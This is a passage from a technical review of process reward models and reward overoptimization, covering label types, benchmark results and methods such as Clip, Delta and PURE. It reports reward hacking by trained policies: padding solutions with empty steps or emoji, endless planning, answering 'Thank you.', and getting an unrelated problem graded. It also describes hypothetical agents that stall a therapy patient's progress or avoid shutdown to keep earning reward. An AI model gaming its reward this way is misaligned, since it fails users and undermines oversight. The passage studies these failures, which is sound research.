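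Choosing a good SAE for this work is also difficult. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests. Two are particularly relevant to separating reward from forecast. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) tests whether removing features for an unwanted concept reduces a classifier's dependence on it. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing features for one concept leaves probes for related concepts intact.

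SCR and TPP both failed the audit. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs received more training, so an untrained SAE would appear better than a trained one. With 50 features removed, TPP averaged 0.094 on a single SAE, but its score varied so much across random seeds that a difference of less than 0.083 between two runs could be noise.

The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that tests whether a few features are enough to identify each of many concepts. It uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five, and its results varied by only about 0.2% between runs, but Chanin found that it distinguished poorly between close variants of the same SAE design. It also measures only whether information is present. To find out whether a reward model uses that information, a developer would still have to suppress the features and see whether the scores of confident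 and cautious replies move closer together.

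## Process reward models, where the kind of label is known

Someone who claims to have found a forecast inside a chat reward model can't check the claim against the training labels, because raters don't record whether they judged a reply or guessed at its consequences. Process reward models (PRMs) for mathematics allow a better check, because their developers know whether each label was a judgment of the step or the success rate of solutions continued from it, which is a forecast by construction. A good detection method should be able to distinguish models trained on these two kinds of label.

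### How Monte Carlo labels work

Monte Carlo labelling needs only problems with known answers. A language model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps, for example at blank lines. For each step, a model called the completer takes the problem and the solution up to that step and finishes the solution several times, usually eight. The program counts how many attempts reach the known answer. If $K$ of $N$ attempts succeed, the soft label for the step is $K/N$. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 if none does. Developers then train the PRM to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. They usually base this approach on Math-Shepherd, a method and dataset that Peiyi Wang and colleagues published in 2024.

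Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* that $K/N$ is an unbiased estimate of value, though noisy when $N$ is small. But the value depends on the completer, so a better or worse completer would give the same step a different label.

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. Annotators marked each step of solutions to competition problems as positive, neutral or negative.

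An invented problem shows how the two kinds of label can disagree. A jacket costs \$80 after a 20% discount, and the question is what it cost before the discount (\$100). One solution begins, "20% of \$80 is \$16." This is true but unhelpful, because most continuations add the \$16 to \$80 and answer \$96. Only 2 of 8 reach \$100. Another solution begins, "The original price was 80% of \$80, or \$64." This is wrong, but 5 of 8 continuations state that a discount can't raise a price, then start again and reach \$100.

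| Step | Correctness label | Successes | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% of \$80 is \$16" | 1 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "The original price was … \$64" | 0 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |

The correctness label ranks the true step above the false one, and the soft label reverses that order. Both rankings are useful, because someone choosing which unfinished solution to continue should pick the one that starts with the false step, \$64, while someone looking for mistakes should flag that step.

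Sampling error is a separate problem. If the true step really leads to success 25% of the time, all eight continuations will fail in about one labelling out of ten ($0.75^8$), giving the step a hard label of 0. The false step, with a success rate of 62.5%, will get a 0 about once in 2,500 labellings. Sampling a thousand continuations would make a hard label of 1 nearly certain for both steps. The soft labels would settle near 0.25 for the true step and 0.625 for the false one, so the false step would still score higher.

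A perfect completer wouldn't remove the disagreement either. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a hypothetical solver that succeeds from every logically valid partial solution. Once a solution contains a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, the ideal value stays at 0, but a judge of single steps can still give a later, valid step a 1. Researchers often avoid this problem by considering only the first mistake in each solution.

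### The Qwen team's comparison

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on both kinds of label. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each problem, then continued each solution eight times from every step. The team discarded all steps after the first one from which no continuation reached the correct answer.

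For the main comparison, they trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on four datasets: 860,000 solutions with their own Monte Carlo labels, the same solutions with a 72-billion-parameter model's judgment of each step, PRM800K, and Math-Shepherd. All the models trained on Monte Carlo labels in this comparison used hard labels.

They then gave the PRMs two tasks. In the best-of-eight task, a PRM scored eight solutions to each question in seven benchmarks and picked the one with the highest product of step scores. The other task was ProcessBench, which Chujie Zheng and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one, and a model has to find that step or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones, so a model that never reports an error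 gets 0.

| Training labels | Solutions | Best-of-eight accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judgments by a larger model, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human judgments, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The models in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tasks. This is roughly what one would expect from the difference in labels, since a good forecast helps with choosing an answer and a good judgment helps with locating an error. But the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tasks, so the reversal holds only for the Qwen team's own Monte Carlo labels.

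The best-of-eight result is also weak evidence. A majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, better than all four models. Monte Carlo labels beat human labels by one point, and more than two thirds of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9 and 37.1.

The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, and it depends on difficulty. On grade-school problems, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo model beat the one trained on human labels, 74.0 to 68.2. On olympiad problems it lost, 19.4 to 50.7, partly because it accepted only 41% of the flawless solutions, compared with 87% for the human-label model. Labels that forecast success could well cause this. If only one continuation in twenty succeeds from a correct step in a hard problem, all eight sampled continuations will fail about two thirds of the time, and the correct step will get a 0. But the model trained on Math-Shepherd's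 data had the opposite fault, accepting 94% of the flawless olympiad solutions and finding only 7% of the errors.

### Three signs of a forecast

Zhang and colleagues also found three patterns that a developer could look for in a PRM whose labels are unknown. One is which way of combining step scores works best for scoring a whole solution. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct. But if each is a forecast of the final result, multiplying them counts the same doubts several times, and the last score should be the best guide because it takes the whole solution into account. Suppose one solution has forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. The second has the higher product, 0.29 compared with 0.27, even though the first ends with a much higher chance of being right.

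The last score did work better for the team's Monte Carlo models, and worse for the models trained on judgments. With Math-Shepherd's data, best-of-eight accuracy was 65.4 using the last score and 64.3 using the product. With PRM800K, it was 64.7 using the last score and 65.6 using the lowest. But for three Monte Carlo models released by other groups, the last score did slightly worse than the product. The last score's advantage also disappeared when the PRMs chose among answers from a 72-billion-parameter model, even for the team's own model trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

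Another sign is which step gets the lowest score. Four released models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the models had come to assess outcomes more than reasoning. They describe only one of the four, Math-Shepherd's, as trained on Monte Carlo labels. Two others learned from labels on whole responses, so the pattern may reflect training on outcomes in general.

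This test would be more informative if researchers separated solutions with right final answers from those with wrong ones. When the final answer is wrong, a forecast should fall as recovery becomes less likely, so the lowest score should come near the end. When the final answer is right, the last forecast should be among the highest. A score for each step's correctness should be lowest at the mistake in both cases.

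The most direct sign that a process reward model scores outcomes is that it misses flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. ProcessBench has 521 such solutions. Math-Shepherd's released model located the error in 13.9% of them, averaged over four groups of problems. The fairest comparison is between two models that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same starting point. The one trained on PRM800K located 38.2% of these errors, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8%. One of the four groups has only seven solutions, but counting every solution equally still gives 33% and 4%.

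This test separates the two readings of the score because the completed solution has a flawed step but the right answer, so a low score is more likely to be a judgment of the step than a forecast of the outcome. But the model trained on human labels missed most of the errors, so missing them doesn't prove that a score is a forecast. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) suggests that an imbalance in the training data is another cause. Correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even within wrong solutions, in PRM800K and elsewhere, and a model trained on such data tends to give too much credit.

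### Comparing the labels on the same solutions

The human labels in the Qwen study, PRM800K, cover different problems and solutions from the Monte Carlo labels, which could explain part of the gap. The larger model judged the same 860,000 solutions as the Monte Carlo labels, and its judgments raised F1 by 6.4 points over them, compared with 16.4 points for PRM800K. The remaining 10 points could come from the larger model's mistakes or from something else about PRM800K.

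Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *DuaShepherd*, trained one model on PRM800K's correctness labels and another on Math-Shepherd's estimates of the chance of success, then used both models to label Math-Shepherd's solutions. They trained a new network on both sets of labels, with a separate output for each. On ProcessBench, the correctness output had an F1 of 59.0 and the success output had 27.2. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison because both outputs were trained on the same solutions, but the labels came from models, so each output may have inherited other differences between the original datasets.

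The two outputs were much closer at choosing among 64 answers. Their accuracies differed by 2 points or less on answers from two of the three models, and the correctness output was 6.6 points ahead on answers from the third. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on correctness labels and on Monte Carlo labels, and both had an average accuracy of 66.3% at picking answers. So a developer can't learn much about a PRM's labels from how well it picks answers.

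A developer can learn more about an unknown score from solutions with wrong answers. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the two outputs over all solutions, but only 0.39 among those with wrong answers. The overall correlation is higher because both outputs tend to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A developer who compared an unknown score with known examples of each kind on a mixed set of solutions could therefore easily conclude that the two kinds were interchangeable.

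Chen and colleagues found that a model trained on correctness was better at detecting early errors, and a model trained on success rates was better at detecting late ones. A forecast of success should drop less after an early mistake, since the solver still has time to fix it. Noise might also hurt early forecasts, because a sampled success rate is least accurate when the true rate is near one half, as Sun and colleagues note. But noise doesn't explain why the model trained on success rates was better at detecting late errors.

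Human step labels may contain some forecasting. According to Wu and colleagues, PRM800K's instructions require a positive step to make progress towards the solution, and raters need some foresight to recognize progress. Wu and colleagues merged the positive and neutral labels before training, so the merged labels mainly distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. The true step in the jacket problem would then count as correct however little it helped.

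### Cleaning and replacing Monte Carlo labels

Researchers usually describe the disagreement between Monte Carlo labels and human labels as noise. Their methods for reducing it help show how much is ordinary noise and how much arises because the two kinds of label measure different things.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared where Monte Carlo labels place the first error with where people marked it in ProcessBench. The labels placed the error too early mostly on questions the completer rarely solved. With a strong Qwen completer, they placed it too late mostly on questions the completer usually solved, since it could correct a mistake and still reach the right answer. A better completer may therefore produce fewer labels that are too early but more that are too late.

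Their method uses questions that the completer often solves. For steps shortly before the first step with no successes, it divides the step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If the completer solved the jacket problem half the time, the correction would raise the true step's score from 0.25 to 0.5 and the false step's from 0.625 to 1. This allows for a weak completer, but the false step still scores higher than the true one.

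A PRM trained on 197,000 of these solutions reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human-labeled PRM800K. This is good evidence that cleaner Monte Carlo labels can compete with human ones. But the gain came on the easier problems. On olympiad problems the PRM still scored lower, 45.9 to 50.7, and it accepted only 48% of the flawless solutions. Either the completer's limitations still affect the score, or the score still partly measures how hard the problem is.

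Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the clearest evidence that label errors don't come mainly from too few samples. They compared hard Monte Carlo labels from seven models with human labels in PRM800K, and the two agreed on 61–67% of steps. Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model had a lower F1 (0.55) than labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model (0.70). The Monte Carlo labels stayed far from the human ones no matter how many continuations the researchers sampled.

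Their remedy has two stages, which improved ProcessBench results by similar amounts:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| Repairs no longer count as successes | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| Model also revises doubtful labels | 57.4 | 75.9 |

In the first stage, a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the jacket problem, all five recoveries from \$64 would become failures, so the false step would have 0 successes and a hard label of 0. The true step would keep its 2 successes and its hard label of 1. The label would then measure whether the solver can succeed without correcting the step, rather than whether it can still succeed at all.

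In the second stage, the trained PRM scores its own training data, the labels that differ greatly from its scores are replaced with those scores, and the PRM is trained again. This mainly corrects low labels on correct steps where the completer failed later. Each stage added 13–14 points, which is at best rough evidence that the kind of label and noise each account for half the problem, because the model that detects repairs also adds new information about which steps are wrong.

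The same results suggest that Monte Carlo labels don't generally make a PRM good at picking answers. With plain Monte Carlo labels, the PRM's picks were less accurate than a single answer from the answering model, which scored 72.7% by choosing the most likely word at each step. Cleaner labels improved performance on both tasks.

Some methods only make the forecast more accurate. Sun and colleagues model the error in a success rate estimated from a few samples, and report gains of about 1–2 points in picking answers and guiding a search. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count $K$ out of $N$, which treats 2 of 8 as uncertain evidence about a success rate rather than as the rate itself. Neither approach would change the order of the jacket steps.

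Stricter labels can make things worse. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats steps with only a few successes as the least reliable of those labelled correct. But it defines a reliable step as one with a high enough success rate, so the true step about \$16 would count as unreliable and the false one about \$64 as reliable. Performance on both tasks fell as Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successes needed for a positive label. In the jacket problem, requiring at least three successes would label both steps wrongly.

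Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid sampling continuations for most labels. They measure how much a step $s$ changes a language model's probability for the correct answer $A$ to question $q$, compared with its probabilities for $M$ plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}$$

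Suppose the true step about \$16 lowers the probability of the correct answer, \$100, from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the probability of \$96, the only wrong answer considered, from 0.2 to 0.4. The step's contrastive label is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −1.4. The label therefore penalizes a true step for shifting probability from the correct answer to the wrong one, much as an advantage would.

Even so, it did better than plain Monte Carlo labels on the same 80,000 solutions, with an F1 of 34.6 against 27.7. Using a Monte Carlo label for the first step and contrastive labels for the rest gave 36.8, and adding the change in success rate to the Monte Carlo label gave 36.6. Much of the improvement may therefore come from measuring what a step changes, which removes some of the influence of the problem's difficulty and of earlier steps. The gain from contrastive labels was 14 points on grade-school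 problems but less than 1 point on the MATH benchmark.

These studies suggest that using few samples explains little of the gap between Monte Carlo and human labels. The completer's weaknesses and the counting of repaired mistakes as successes seem to explain more. A cleaner experiment would collect human judgments of the steps in one large set of solutions, estimate success rates for the same steps from hundreds of continuations by several completers, and train otherwise identical PRMs on each set of labels.

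### Current process reward models

The strongest PRM in the Qwen study uses both kinds of label. Zhang and colleagues labelled 3 million solutions by Monte Carlo sampling and kept only the 1.5 million on which a language model judging the steps agreed with those labels about where the error was. The 7-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and finds 53.9% of the errors in solutions with right answers. The 72-billion-parameter version reaches 78.3 and 58.1%. The agreement rule removes both random errors and steps that a completer could repair, so we can't tell from the improvement which removal mattered more.

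In a comparison from September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found this model the strongest overall on ProcessBench, although the paper's own method beat it on the MATH portion. General reasoning models can do better without special training. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in the Qwen study when asked to check solutions step by step.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) recommends that researchers report both how well a PRM finds wrong steps and how well it picks out right answers, because these are different abilities. A developer choosing a PRM also needs to know how its labels were made, especially before using it in reinforcement learning, where a policy can learn to exploit the scores.

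## Overoptimization when milestones are paid as if they were goals

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of overoptimization, and researchers still use its curves to describe the problem.

Collecting human ratings throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. They optimized either by reinforcement learning or by sampling $n$ replies and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-$n$).

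The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, which measures how much the distribution of replies has changed. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gain under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and falls to zero when $d$ reaches 5. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more labels, led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline.

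Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2024), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues combined the scores of several reward models, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models shared some mistakes.

### An error that more labels don't shrink

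In the Gao, Schulman and Hilton experiment, the proxy fails because it copies the gold model imperfectly, and more labels improve the copy. With conflation, the target itself is wrong, so more labels don't help. Under the conditions of the proof described earlier, they only make the learned score converge to value plus a constant. Combining several reward models wouldn't help either, since they would all converge to the same function.

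The gold score cannot reveal this error either. If the people who trained the gold model preferred replies for what they expected to follow, the gold model learned their forecasts, and so did every proxy trained on its labels. The gap between the gold and proxy scores measures only how poorly the proxy reproduces the gold model. Both scores could rise while the policy lost most of what people actually want. Each episode in that experiment was a single reply, so the policy had no milestone to return to, but the gold score still could not have revealed a false belief the raters shared.

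The usual remedy is to stop training before the decline. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical version of this advice in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a very capable agent pursuing a fixed, imperfect goal tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also argue that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. To find that amount in practice, a developer needs a measure of success that doesn't share the training score's error.

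### Three states and one bad loop

Marklund and colleagues (2025) used a simple environment to show how slightly conflating milestones with goals can ruin the result. The environment has three states, here called the common state, the milestone and the goal. In every state the agent can choose to stay or move.

| State | Intrinsic reward | "Stay" leads to | "Move" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | common state | milestone with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise common state |
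| Milestone | −1 | milestone | goal |
| Goal | $M$ | common state | common state |

The task never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step. Marklund and colleagues use $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$ for their diagrams. With these values, an agent that always moves spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one at the milestone and one at the goal. A round averages 17 steps and earns 0 − 1 + 20 = 19, so the average reward per step is 19/17, or about 1.12. No policy does better. The worst policy moves to the milestone and stays there, averaging −1.

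In an endless task, the value of a state is the total by which future rewards are expected to exceed this best average. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can be set to 0. From the goal, the agent collects 20, uses up one step worth 1.12 on average, and is back in the common state. From the milestone, it pays 1, uses up one step and is at the goal:

$$V(\text{goal}) = 20 - \tfrac{19}{17} + 0 \approx 18.9$$

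$$V(\text{milestone}) = -1 - \tfrac{19}{17} + V(\text{goal}) \approx 16.8$$

The milestone is nearly as valuable as the goal because the goal is only one step away, but its intrinsic reward is still the lowest of the three.

Suppose the agent trains on a score that mixes the two, $(1-\beta)r + \beta V$, where $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. The common state scores 0, the milestone $-1 + 17.8\beta$ and the goal $20 - 1.1\beta$. An agent that stays at the milestone collects the milestone's score at every step. One that always moves collects the milestone's and the goal's scores once every 17 steps. Staying gives a higher total when the milestone scores more than one sixteenth as much as the goal, which happens when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.126.

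| $\beta$ | Average score for staying at the milestone | Average score for always moving | True average reward of the policy that scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 2.10 | −1 |

A fully trained agent does nothing wrong when $\beta$ is 0.12 but does as badly as possible when it is 0.13. A developer who tested agents on a series of slightly conflated scores would see no gradual decline before the failure. At the threshold, the milestone scores only about 1.24 and the goal 19.9, so the scores would probably look sensible to a reader.

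The threshold depends on the environment. With the same wait of 15 steps and a very large prize, it falls to about 0.07, and with longer waits it falls towards 0. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ make the worst policy optimal. Their proof guarantees this for a $\beta$ of 0.01, for example, when the average wait exceeds 300 steps and the prize exceeds 90,000. A score learned from single-step comparisons has a $\beta$ of 1, so with a wait of 15 steps, any prize above about 1.08 is enough to make the worst policy optimal.

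The same environment shows why a gold scorer can miss the problem. Suppose the gold scorer has learned the values 0, 16.8 and 18.9, and a proxy copies them perfectly. As training moves the agent from a full round to the milestone, the average gold score rises from 2.1 to 16.8, while the true average falls from 1.12 to −1. The experiment shows no overoptimization because the gold and proxy scores are always equal.

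Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to stay at the milestone, because an agent that stays there gets no increase in value and still receives −1 per step.

### Which real tasks look like this

Marklund and colleagues find that an environment is sensitive to conflating reward with value when high-reward states can't be visited often, but some high-value states with well-below-average reward can. Many ordinary tasks seem to fit this description, because a finished job usually can't be finished again, while the stage just before the end can be prolonged.

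Their main hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a reward model has learned from professionals' transcripts that short abstentions are good signs, a policy can earn reward in every session by never helping the patient progress beyond them. Curing the patient would end the sessions, and with them the rewards. They make a similar argument about shutdown. If the designer's goal is for the system to shut down, a score that treats milestones as goals rewards steps towards shutdown, and an agent can keep earning those rewards only by staying on.

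The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. It also applies only to an agent that has found the highest-scoring policy. An agent that learns slowly, or that developers stop early, may never discover that waiting at the milestone scores higher.

Marklund and colleagues' best real example comes from *Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). To test for exploitation, Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In some games the reward model's score climbed while the game score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent in Montezuma's Revenge that had to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the rung was easy to reach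 and it could earn reward there repeatedly, whereas reaching the key and finishing the level would have ended the game.

The behaviour matches the theory closely, but the source of the ladder's score is less certain. Much of the feedback in the Atari study came from a program that compared clips by game score and made no forecasts. The study also treated clips of expert play as better than the agent's early attempts. Experts climb the ladder, so the network could have learned to score the climb highly even if no rater expected it to lead to a key. The score was probably value-like either way, which is enough to trap the agent, but the example doesn't show that raters' forecasts made it so.

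A second game, Private Eye, shows why the distinction needs checking. The agent walked back and forth under a window where a suspect was hiding, and sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward near misses, which they consider a separate problem from conflation. A missed jump may resemble a catch closely enough for the network to reward it, even though it doesn't make a catch more likely.

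### A return of 146 for empty steps

For language models that solve mathematics problems, the milestone is a partial solution that is going well. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on such milestones. It received a reward for a correct final answer, plus a PRM's score for every step. The PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels, so its scores were forecasts.

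Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the PRM's scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data and later got worse. The solutions had also grown steadily longer. In one example, the policy opened with steps such as "Understand pattern." (score 0.98) and "Establish formula." (0.96), never did any mathematics, and then wrote steps that were only an emoji or a single word, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

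The forecasts explain part of this. "Understand pattern." changes nothing about the problem, so a solver who takes over afterwards should succeed about as often as before, and a high score is a fair forecast. The mistake is adding that score to the total again for each empty step, just as the conflated score gives reward again for each step at the milestone. The later scores are harder to defend, since a solution that has turned into emoji is unlikely to succeed. They were low, so the PRM had partly detected the problem, but any score above 0 still raises the total.

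A PRM trained on correctness labels would probably have had the same weakness, because an empty step isn't wrong. The experiment therefore can't show that forecasts were necessary for the failure.

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces anything above 0 with 0. Most steps then earn nothing and bad steps earn a penalty, so padding no longer pays. The second, called Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores. If $u_k$ is the PRM's score after step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps, the payment for step $k$ is

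$$\text{Delta}_k = \begin{cases} u_k - u_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ u_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

If we add these from step $k$ onward, every later score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only $u_k$ is left. The total from that step on is $u_k$ times the weight the developer gives the PRM, plus the reward for a correct answer.

Delta resembles potential-based shaping but subtracts in the opposite order. Shaping rewards each step with the new score minus the old one. If the potential returns to 0 when the solution ends, the shaping rewards from step $k$ onward add up to $-u_{k-1}$. That sum is fixed before the policy chooses step $k$, so it can't affect which step is best. The Delta total can affect this because it depends on the chosen step's own score.

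An invented solution with four steps shows the difference. The PRM gives the question alone a score of 0.5.

| Step | Score | Total from here, raw scores | Total from here, Delta | Total from here, shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.8 |

Suppose a correct answer is worth 5, as in the experiment, and the policy chooses between two steps. One scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, and the other scores 0.3 and leads to one 70% of the time. Delta gives them totals of 0.9 + 3.0 = 3.9 and 0.3 + 3.5 = 3.8, so training favours the worse step. Shaping instead adds the same amount to 3.0 and 3.5, so the better step stays ahead.

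Delta therefore lacks shaping's guarantee, but it limits how far ahead the PRM's scores count. Over a whole solution, Delta's rewards add up to only the first step's score. Later steps still get credit for their own scores, because the training algorithm credits each step only with rewards from that step on, and each step's score is subtracted from the reward for the step before it. Each step is credited for its own score and for the final answer, and gains nothing from the scores of any padding that follows it.

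Clip and Delta together raised accuracy to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% from rewarding correct answers alone. Across six models on MATH, the gain over this baseline was less than one point when the policy always chose the most likely word, and one model did slightly worse. With random sampling, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points. These two corrections removed nearly all the damage, but the PRM then added little beyond the checked answers.

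Simpler remedies worked less well. When Gao and colleagues added pointless or repeated steps to a correct solution, the padded version could still earn a higher return than the original, whether they subtracted a fixed penalty per step or divided the scores by the number of steps.

### The same failure without forecasts

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, come closer to separating the effect of forecasts from the effect of adding up scores. They trained their PRM on PRM800K, a set of human labels for whether each step is correct, so its scores were mainly judgments of correctness. When they added up those scores, accuracy still collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

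In one form of the failure, the policy described how it would solve the problem but never solved it. Planning steps contain few errors, so they scored well, while calculations sometimes went wrong and lost points. Even if every step were judged correctly, the policy would still score more by planning forever. A policy can get stuck repeating a milestone even when no rater has forecast an outcome, as long as each repeat earns a positive score.

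Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps are credited with 0. If three steps score 0.9, −0.4 and 0.7, the first two are each credited with −0.4 and the third with 0. Adding another step that scores 0.9 doesn't change these credits.

| Training signal | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
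|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | about 30 at step 80 |
| Step scores, minimum | 48.3 |
| Correct answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

(The paper reports an average of 49.3 for the minimum on its own, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3.) The gain in the last row comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small benchmark of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks.

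Without any checked answers, PURE only delayed the failure. Around step 270 the score rose sharply while accuracy dropped, and the policy had begun to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM scoring each step from the text so far, with no information about whether anything will follow. The failure is best described as a scoring error on an unusual input, since PRM800K contains attempted solutions and gave the PRM little basis for scoring empty ones. A correct forecast of the outcome would have given these replies a low score, because a finished reply without an answer has no chance of being right.

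Adding a step always raises a sum of positive scores but can never raise a minimum, so summing rewards long replies, while taking the minimum rewards replies too short to contain a mistake.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found two kinds of overoptimization in *ScalePRM*, using reward models that write a verdict on each step. When 40% of the reward depended on the fraction of correct steps, policies split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three right steps and one wrong one has a fraction of 0.75, and splitting the three right steps into nineteen raises it to 0.95. Under a different rule, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, policies put the whole solution into a single step.

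A third exploit did not depend on how the scores were combined. Policies added an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model graded that problem instead. It gave perfect scores while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero. None of the three exploits involved a forecast, because these reward models had learned to judge steps.

### A forecast that resists padding

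If forecasts were the main cause of these failures, a reward built entirely from a forecast should fail quickly. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) built one in *Linking Process to Outcome*, and it held up better than the alternatives they tested. Their method, conditional reward modeling, trains a network to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that a solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$, given that it hasn't done so before. The probability that a solution with $T$ steps ends correctly is then

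$$S(T) = \big(1-h(1)\big)\big(1-h(2)\big)\cdots\big(1-h(T)\big)$$

The reward for each step is $\ln(1 - h(t))$, so the rewards for a whole solution add up to $\ln S(T)$. If two steps have $h$ values of 0.1 and 0.2, their rewards are −0.11 and −0.22, which add up to −0.33, the natural logarithm of 0.72. No step's reward can exceed 0, so padding a solution with extra steps never raises its total reward.

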